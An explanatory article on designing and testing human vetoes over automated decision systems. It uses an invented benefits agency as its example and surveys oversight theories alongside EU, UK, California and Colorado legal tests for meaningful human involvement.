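# Human vetoes over automated decisions: design, explanation and tests of real oversight

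## What a human veto is and what makes it more than nominal

Public agencies, employers, banks and online platforms use automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or proposes them through a score, rank, flag or recommendation. A tax office uses one to pick returns for audit, a recruiter to rank applicants, and a delivery platform to suspend couriers whose accounts look fraudulent. The institution that uses the system is the deployer, and the person whose case the system handles is the affected person. Because these systems make mistakes, deployers often give an employee a human veto, which is the power to stop a proposed decision from taking effect. The employee who holds this power over individual cases is the reviewer.

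A human veto provides only nominal oversight if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces. The software then decides the outcome in practice, and the reviewer's signature only makes the decision look checked. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer is able and willing to change the outcome and examines the case before accepting the system's output. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because an approved case can look the same in the file whether or not anyone read it.

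The example throughout is an invented benefits agency that pays income support. Every month, it runs a model to find claimants who may no longer qualify, and the model proposes 10,000 payment suspensions. Of these, 9,000 are correct because the claimant's circumstances have changed. The other 1,000 are wrong, for example because an employer filed a wage under someone else's number or the software read a one-off back payment as a regular salary. A caseworker can veto any of the 10,000 suspensions.

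### From data to outcome

Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), described the usual sequence for building and using a model in its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Developers first clean and format raw data. They then train candidate models on the data and compare the results until they settle on one. The chosen model produces probability scores, which an application turns into predictions, decisions or actions.

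At the benefits agency, the data are wages reported by employers, bank interest and address records. The model has learned from past cases which combinations of these tend to go with lost entitlement, and it gives each claimant a score that estimates the chance they no longer qualify. Someone at the agency has to choose a threshold, and the software proposes a suspension for every claimant who scores above it. A lower threshold finds more overpayments but also flags more people who are still entitled, so choosing it is a policy decision, even though it looks like a technical setting on screen. The outcome comes last, when the payment stops.

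People can intervene at any point in this chain. A clerk can correct a wage record, a manager can reject the model, and a policy team can move the threshold. The reviewer intervenes late, after the proposal and before the payment stops, which limits what a veto can do. The reviewer sees only the cases the model put forward, so a claimant who scored below the threshold is never seen, whether or not the agency is paying that person correctly. A veto also corrects one case without fixing the cause. If a faulty wage feed produced the error, it will produce more next month.

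### Veto, override, appeal and the power to stop the system

Three other powers sit close to the veto, and policies often run them together.

| Power | What it acts on | When it acts | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | One proposed decision | Before it takes effect | The caseworker blocks a suspension and the payment continues |
| Override | One decision, which the reviewer replaces with another | Usually before it takes effect | The caseworker substitutes a reduced payment for the full suspension |
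| Appeal | One decision already in force | Afterwards, at the affected person's request | The claimant asks for reinstatement and arrears |
| Power to stop the system | Every decision the system would make | At any time | The director halts the model after finding the faulty wage feed |

A claimant who has to appeal a decision that a reviewer could have vetoed may go several weeks without rent money, and must also know how to appeal. Overriding a decision requires more of the reviewer than vetoing it, because the reviewer must also judge what should happen instead.

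The power to stop the system usually belongs to someone other than the reviewer who vetoes single decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight monitors many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the paper's example, a hospital uses software to read head scans. The radiologist changes the report for one patient, and the clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues want information to pass between these levels, so that a front-line reviewer who finds a problem that correcting one case won't fix can raise it with people who can deal with it.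 If a caseworker vetoes forty suspensions made for the same bad reason and has nobody to tell, the system will keep producing them.

### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents seldom use the word "veto". They refer instead to a human "in the loop", and PDPC gives one of the clearer official definitions. With a human in the loop, the software only recommends, and nothing happens until a person gives an affirmative command. For example, a doctor may consult a diagnostic tool but still makes the diagnosis. With a human out of the loop, the software carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. Grab, a ride-hailing company, matches drivers to trips this way because it makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. With a human over the loop, which PDPC also calls "on the loop", a person monitors the system and can take control or adjust it when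 something goes wrong, as when a driver changes a satellite-navigation route to avoid congestion.

Later writers have used "over the loop" in a different sense. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take up a usage in which the people over the loop set the system's goals and constraints before it acts. They are writing about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through long chains of small actions. They argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, while looking for patterns afterwards is too coarse to prevent some of the harm, so people must write down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance. They mean this to supplement intervention in individual cases. In this newer sense, the benefits agency might forbid the software to propose a suspension for anyone in hospital. In PDPC's sense, the phrase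 would describe an official watching a dashboard, so a contract that promises a human "over the loop" could mean either arrangement.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor does more harm than good when people apply it to deployed decision systems. They trace it to control engineering, where the loop is a real circuit. Sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends commands back to the machinery, and a human supervisor can sit on an extension of that circuit. A decision about a benefit has no such return path. They also notice that people mix two meanings of "in the loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop is giving you information, normally without expecting you to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what the machine does. This lets a deployer truthfully say that a caseworker is in the loop when the caseworker only receives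 a copy of the list. Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

Their complaint is persuasive about marketing. But the loop vocabulary is now built into guidance on AI governance, and designers have to translate it into something checkable.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but replace the spatial picture with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no effective decision, the person is in the loop, a role Baum and Laux call a gate. If the decision goes through anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop, and the role is a switch. On an established scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer acts only with human approval at level 5, and the human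 has a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux see this step as a change in the kind of role the human has, while the scale presents it as one more increment.

Both arrangements give the agency's caseworker a veto. With a gate, each suspension waits until the caseworker confirms it. With a switch, each suspension takes effect on a set date unless the caseworker blocks it. Suppose 10,000 suspensions are due, 9,000 of them correct, in a month when influenza keeps every caseworker out of the office. An agency with the gate suspends nobody and overpays 9,000 people. An agency with the switch suspends all 10,000, including the 1,000 whose payments should have continued.

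Baum and Laux also sort switches by timing. A synchronous reviewer can intervene before an individual decision takes effect. An asynchronous reviewer reads logs or audits afterwards and can change only how the system treats later cases. An anticipatory reviewer sets limits beforehand, as in the newer sense of "over the loop". Only the synchronous reviewer can save a particular claimant from a wrong suspension. Even a caseworker who clears the list just once a week is synchronous if no payment stops until the list is clear.

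The test must be applied to each decision separately, because one person can have different degrees of control over different parts of a system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The agency's caseworker might likewise decide whether a suspension goes ahead but have no influence over who appears on the list.

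A person can serve as a gate without exercising care. If a caseworker must click "approve" on every suspension but does so without reading, the decision depends on the caseworker's click but gets no oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. By that standard, a well-prepared person at a switch may protect claimants better than a careless person at a gate.

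Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role, because a gate is part of the process that needs overseeing. This is partly a choice of words, and they accept that the same person may hold both roles. Their practical worry is that a caseworker whose approval keeps the queue moving has conflicting jobs, since they must both produce suspensions and question them. Where nobody else is available to question the suspensions, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person at a higher level review aggregate patterns, and building the software to show the caseworker where their judgement departs from an outside benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the conflict.

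### Four conditions on the reviewer

A process diagram usually shows whether the reviewer is a gate or a switch, but not whether the reviewer is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk to be the main aim of oversight. They consider oversight effective, meaning that the person can be relied on to reduce risk, if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A veto is therefore nominal if any one of the four is badly lacking.

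Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This may require a stop button on a factory robot, but with software that rates university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the rating. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button or reviewer input that the workplace ignores by default. The benefits agency would have a pseudo-option if its caseworkers recorded vetoes in a system that the payment run did not use. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is not a pseudo-option if it works.

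Taking away a meaningful choice also seems to change how overseers see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This suggests that people whose veto has no effect may stop feeling like reviewers, but the findings are about perceptions and don't show that such people catch fewer errors.

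Sterz and colleagues use "epistemic access" to mean knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the task. Gaube and colleagues break this down into three conditions that are easier to check against a screen: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and the reviewer has to interpret it correctly. A caseworker who sees only a name, a score of 0.91 and two buttons fails the first condition, because nothing on the screen could show that the wage belonged to another person. A caseworker with a forty-page file and the wage record on page 31 may well fail the second. One who finds the record but doesn't know that back payments are exempt fails the third.

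Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe sleep deprivation and intoxication are obvious ways to lose it, but the failure that matters for office work is inattention. Sterz and colleagues write that oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and they attribute the problem to the job rather than the person's character. They count someone who slams a stop button in a split second as having decided, so speed alone does not rule out self-control.

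*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how such work feels. In four workshops, people with a background in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was small and qualitative, meant to gather design requirements, and did not measure how attention declines over months. But the participants were fresh and knew that researchers were interested in how they did the task, unlike a caseworker late in the afternoon. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. Sterz and colleagues think it can damage self-control, knowledge and intentions.

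The remaining condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues' most extreme example is a racist who oversees an admissions system and marks down applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. That person has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse. Ordinary conflicts of interest are probably a more common problem. A personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look best faces a conflict when fairness means inviting someone with a lower rating. At the benefits agency, a caseworker whose appraisal depends on the number of suspensions completed has a reason to approve them. So does one who must write a report after every veto but not after an approval, since Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who doubt they could justify an intervention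 may not make it. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists fitting intentions alongside expertise in its profile of a suitable operator.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which power, knowledge and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. This is why they say that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an agency denies its caseworkers the claimant's file and then blames them for a wrong suspension, it is blaming people who, on this account, were not responsible for it.

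Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say that a reviewer must be effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is sufficient. This is the weak point of the account. Someone inspecting the agency could use the four conditions to expose a sham veto within a day, but not to decide whether a reasonably good veto was good enough.

### Meaningful human control

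"Meaningful human control", a somewhat older idea, applies to the whole arrangement of people and software, of which the reviewer may be only a small part. The phrase began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force but had not worked out what control meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by observing that being in the loop is not enough, because a person whose task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. Drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions, they proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

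A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons or facts changed. Good results alone do not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies perfectly. It was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The agency's model could go wrong in the same way. The agency's reason for suspending a claimant is that the person no longer qualifies, but the model might be responding to a recent change of address, which often accompanies a new job. Most of its proposals may then be right, but it will still flag a claimant who moved to escape a violent partner.

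To address which reasons a system should track, Baum and colleagues use a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the single action, and distal ones, such as plans, values and institutional norms. A self-driving car can respond correctly to each reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A benefits model might apply the income limit correctly in every case it flags while the agency drifts from its purpose of paying people what they are owed.

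Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If no single person meets both requirements, a responsibility gap opens. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military case, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same gap could open in a benefits office if the data team knows that the model misreads irregular earnings but trusts the caseworkers to notice, while the caseworkers sign because they trust that the model has already checked the earnings. Appointing a responsible manager will not close the gap by itself, because a manager "who neither understands nor can change the system fails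 tracing" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

Neither condition requires a person at each decision, but some critics of autonomous weapons hold that control requires a human operator to make a decision close in time to every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They argue that control can operate at a distance if the system reliably responds to the right reasons and somebody with proper understanding answers for it, though they doubted that military procedures of the time would secure this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* interprets tracking more strictly and would fail any system that runs autonomously and allows intervention only in extreme cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's text does not support such a general rule, since they allow any number of layers of software between the human and the effect.

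A veto is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. A simple program that stops a payment when the claimant reports a wage above the limit could satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions without a reviewer, if an official understands the program and answers for it, while an agency with a large review team could fail both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, so an agency that knowingly accepted wrongful suspensions to save money might qualify. A reviewer who shared that aim would fail Sterz and colleagues' test of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions are the more direct guide to designing a veto, and tracking and tracing are useful as a reminder to examine the model and the people who chose it as well as the reviewer.

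### Measuring a veto at the benefits agency

We must judge whether a veto works by what happens to the 10,000 proposals. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a signal from noise. The reviewer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, letting an error pass or stepping in when there was none, and each needs its own measure.

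- The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer vetoes. At the agency it is the number of wrong suspensions vetoed in a month, divided by 1,000.
- The false veto rate is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer vetoes, which here means the number of correct suspensions vetoed, divided by 9,000.
- The veto rate is the share of all proposals that the reviewer vetoes, right or wrong. Its denominator is 10,000.

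The agency can calculate the veto rate from its logs, and the "override rates" that institutions publish are often veto rates. The catch rate and the false veto rate are harder to obtain because someone has to establish independently which suspensions were wrong. The example assumes that 1,000 were wrong, but a real agency would not know how many were, or for which claimants. Without that knowledge, a veto rate is hard to interpret, since a caseworker who reads every file and one who blocks suspensions at random could have the same rate.

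## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

In the laws described here, lawmakers have written tests of the reviewer's authority, knowledge and conduct, which they use for two purposes. None of these laws requires the benefits agency's caseworkers to catch a particular share of wrong suspensions.

Some laws impose certain duties only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, so a deployer with a real reviewer is exempt from those duties. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works this way, as do California's privacy regulations and the provisions that replaced Article 22 in the UK. Other laws require the deployer to provide human oversight and do not exempt it for doing so. The EU's AI Act is the main example. Colorado's new statute contains one test of each kind.

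### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 comes from a French data protection law of January 1978. Under that law, courts could not base a decision assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing that profiled the person. Public bodies and companies could use such processing for similar decisions, but not as the only basis. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a version of the second rule to every member state, and the GDPR took it over in 2018.

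Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's income support clearly has such an effect. The deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

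Most disputes concern the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a deployer avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button. Europe's data protection regulators rejected that reading in joint guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a deployer cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the software's profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

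A veto can fail this standard whether it is a gate or a switch. If a caseworker confirms each suspension without opening the file, the caseworker is a gate, but the agency's decisions are still solely automated. With a switch, the caseworker's power to block a suspension doesn't count as meaningful involvement if nobody looked at the case before the payment stopped. A later appeal doesn't change this, because Article 22 treats human intervention at that stage as a safeguard the agency owes for an automated decision, not as proof that a human made the decision.

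The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, who asked about the score after the bank refused the loan. The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the contract. The court reasoned that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

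SCHUFA matters to designers because the court considered how much weight the score carried, not only whether a bank employee was present. If the benefits agency bought its scores from a vendor and followed them closely, the vendor might be making automated decisions about claimants it has never dealt with. The judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and it is less clear how far it applies to a score that stays inside one institution.

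It is also hard to tell from outside whether a decision-maker draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But high agreement can also occur because the model is usually right. A flawless caseworker at the benefits agency would veto the 1,000 wrong suspensions and approve the other 9,000, and so agree with the model 90% of the time. If the model improved until 99% of its proposals were correct, the same caseworker would agree with it 99% of the time. A regulator would therefore need to know what the caseworker examined, as well as how often the caseworker agreed with the model.

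### The Uber and Ola cases

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged the accounts and that staff on a specialist risk team made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human contribution was little more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not provided evidence of the team members' qualifications and knowledge. In a companion ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers won access to information about automated decisions that affected their work and pay.

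The two Uber judgments differ mainly in how much the courts were willing to accept without proof. To meet the stricter standard, a deployer needs to show who reviewed the case, what they knew and what they looked at, because a description of the team in a policy document will probably not be enough.

Uber's treatment of drivers later led to a much larger penalty, a fine of €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had automatically deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and that persistently low reviews could lead to permanent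 deactivation. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The fine shows how expensive a breach of Article 22 can be, but it helps little with borderline cases because the regulator classed the deactivations as fully automated. The appeal court had to decide whether an existing team was doing enough, so its ruling is the better guide for someone designing a review team.

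In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which deployers may take them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both agree to it. The change would make fully automated decisions easier to justify in contracts such as loans, but it keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle what counts as token review.

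### The AI Act's duties to provide oversight

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 places part of the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires verification by two people.

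Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A benefits agency would fail to meet this requirement if its caseworkers had no authority to reverse a suspension, or if it had never trained them to read the model's output. The provider would fail in its own duty if it sold the agency a screen on which caseworkers could not recognise a wrong output.

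Together, the two articles come close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. Their weak point is that Article 14 concerns what the system makes possible, so a provider can comply by building an excellent veto function that no caseworker ever uses. Article 26 puts some pressure on the deployer to use it, but neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a review time for each case.

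Appointing a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes, which include recruitment, credit scoring and helping public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The benefits agency's model has the same purpose whether or not a caseworker checks its proposals. If appointing a reviewer did remove a system from the class, any deployer that complied with the oversight duty would no longer be subject to it.

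Article 6 makes exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a later assessment. These exceptions depend mostly on how little the software contributes. They never apply to a system that profiles people, which in EU law includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. The benefits agency's model does this to every claimant, so it would not qualify for an exception however carefully caseworkers checked its output.

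EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, Articles 14 and 26 of the Act are not binding for these systems, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the idea behind the token-review standard into statute. It defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there was no meaningful human involvement in reaching it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

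Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK deployer may generally take significant decisions without a human as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which a benefits agency may well hold. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the test can change without a new Act of Parliament.

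The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new articles for consultation in March 2026. In its earlier guidance on AI, written under the old Article 22, it said that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Deployers can sensibly design to this standard while the draft is open to change, although a court applying Article 22A would start from the words of the statute.

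### California's privacy test and its workplace bill

California's privacy regulations contain the neatest checklist. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and hiring, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts:

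- The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a lender's staff meet all three requirements for a decision, the rules do not cover that decision. The lender then has no duty under these rules to give advance notice of the system or to offer applicants an opt-out or a human appeal. If the staff miss one requirement, for instance because they see only the score, the rules apply. The test would not apply to the benefits agency, because it covers only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, one of which is annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

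California's regulator considered covering tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but dropped that wording. Whether the rules apply now depends on the reviewer's role. A business that uses a ranking model can avoid them by improving its human review, or by making that review sound more thorough than it is.

SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Where an employer relied mainly on the system, the bill would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness accounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The following year, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), with the same broad aim of having a person check an automated case for punishing a worker. For a designer, the main difference from the privacy regulations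 is that these bills make independent checking a condition of acting against the worker, whereas the regulations treat the reviewer as a reason not to apply the rules.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes the replacement as decidedly narrower because it drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the general duty of reasonable care. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers consequential decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and public benefits.

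A deployer has duties under the law only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. This trigger is much broader than California's because software can influence a decision even when a human considers it seriously and makes the final choice.

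The state's attorney general then had to define a more than trivial factor. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, listed four questions to consider: whether the decision maker looked at the output before deciding, whether the decision matches the output, whether the decision maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether the person's judgement was independent of the output. The notice also said that a factor doesn't become trivial just because other factors weighed more.

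The attorney general adopted revised rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text and notes that the rules were not yet final in early December. Under Rule 6.2, the law presumes material influence if the system produces a score, rank, recommendation or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". A recruiter who sees a candidate's score before deciding therefore triggers the presumption, and the employer must produce evidence to rebut it.

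The following kinds of evidence count towards a rebuttal:

- The decision maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output.
- The decision maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The decision maker had the authority to conduct their own review.
- The decision maker had expertise in the subject.
- The deployer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

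In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer whose manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and checks nothing more has no such evidence.

The presumption changed between August and November. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the August draft applied it only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, so a manager who rejected the top-ranked candidate would not have triggered it. In the adopted version, a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, disagreement with the output, so it needs to have kept a record of that disagreement.

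Suppose the Colorado law applies to the benefits agency. (This isn't certain, because the law covers public benefits but defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which may not describe a state agency.) A caseworker sees the model's score, opens the wage records, calls the employer and confirms the suspension. The agency has good evidence on the first factor, and on the others too if it can document the caseworker's time, authority and expertise.

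But the model also determined which claimants the caseworker reviewed. Without its flag, nobody would have opened the file and the payment would have continued. The statute's examples of influence include "constraining" a decision, so a claimant's lawyer could argue that the output affected the outcome even if the review was independent. The rebuttal factors fit the hiring manager, who compares candidates using several kinds of evidence, better than they fit a caseworker who works through a list the model produced.

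Colorado's second test applies after an adverse decision that the system materially influenced. The affected person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly defined this as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's main factors and limitations. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in this review.

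These conditions are among the most demanding in the laws described here, but they leave out the reviewer's incentives, which Sterz and colleagues cover with their condition of fitting intentions. Pressure on a caseworker to complete suspensions breaches Colorado's definition only if it leads the caseworker to default to the system's output.

### Objections from business and privacy groups

Businesses objected to the timetable and reach of Colorado's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to delay the duties until at least twelve months after publishing the final rules, or else to phase them in or allow a grace period. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw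 replied that a policy statement doesn't bind later enforcement and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that companies in technology, banking and other industries raised similar concerns about timing and conflicts with existing laws at a hearing on 26 October.

Crenshaw also asked for the presumption to be narrowed to the standard in the statute. The legal argument has some force, because the statute requires that an output affect the outcome, and a recruiter can glance at a score and ignore it. But the employer controls nearly all the evidence about what the recruiter did, and a rejected candidate has almost no way to prove that the score mattered. A rebuttable presumption makes the employer explain itself. It will be expensive for employers that review applications carefully but keep no record of it.

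The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. EPIC also sent a lawyer to testify at the October hearing.

### The xAI lawsuit

Nobody can yet enforce the Colorado law. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued the state's attorney general over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims that the law burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. The Justice Department argued that the law compelled discrimination.

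The parties then agreed to a pause, which the court approved on 27 April. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from opening an investigation or otherwise beginning enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. The attorney general therefore cannot later punish deployers for what they did during the protected period. Private individuals cannot enforce the law's disclosure and review duties either, because only the attorney general has that power.

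xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. If the clock started on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December 2026, but it will be later if the rules count as finally adopted only at a subsequent step. xAI will also have to adapt its case. Much of the equal-protection argument concerned duties to prevent discrimination, which the new law has dropped. The vagueness argument may transfer more easily, because companies can say that "materially influence" is still unclear.

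A Colorado deployer therefore has duties from 1 January 2027 that the state can't enforce for some time. Putting off the record-keeping would be unwise, because when enforcement begins, the employer that can describe its review process only from memory will have the hardest time rebutting the presumption.

### How an exemption can reward nominal review

The table compares the tests by what they decide and by what happens if a reviewer approves a case unread.

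| Test | What it decides | What the reviewer needs | If the reviewer approves without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | The decision is solely automated and needs a legal exception |
| UK Article 22A | Whether the automated-decision safeguards apply | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | The safeguards apply |
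| California privacy regulations | Whether the rules on automated decisions apply | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other information, authority to change the decision | The rules apply |
| Colorado, material influence | Whether the notice and review duties apply | Independent analysis, with enough time, authority and expertise | The presumption stands and the duties apply |
| Colorado, meaningful human review | Whether the deployer has provided the review a person requested | Authority, training, primary evidence and information about the output, without defaulting to it | The deployer has not provided the review |
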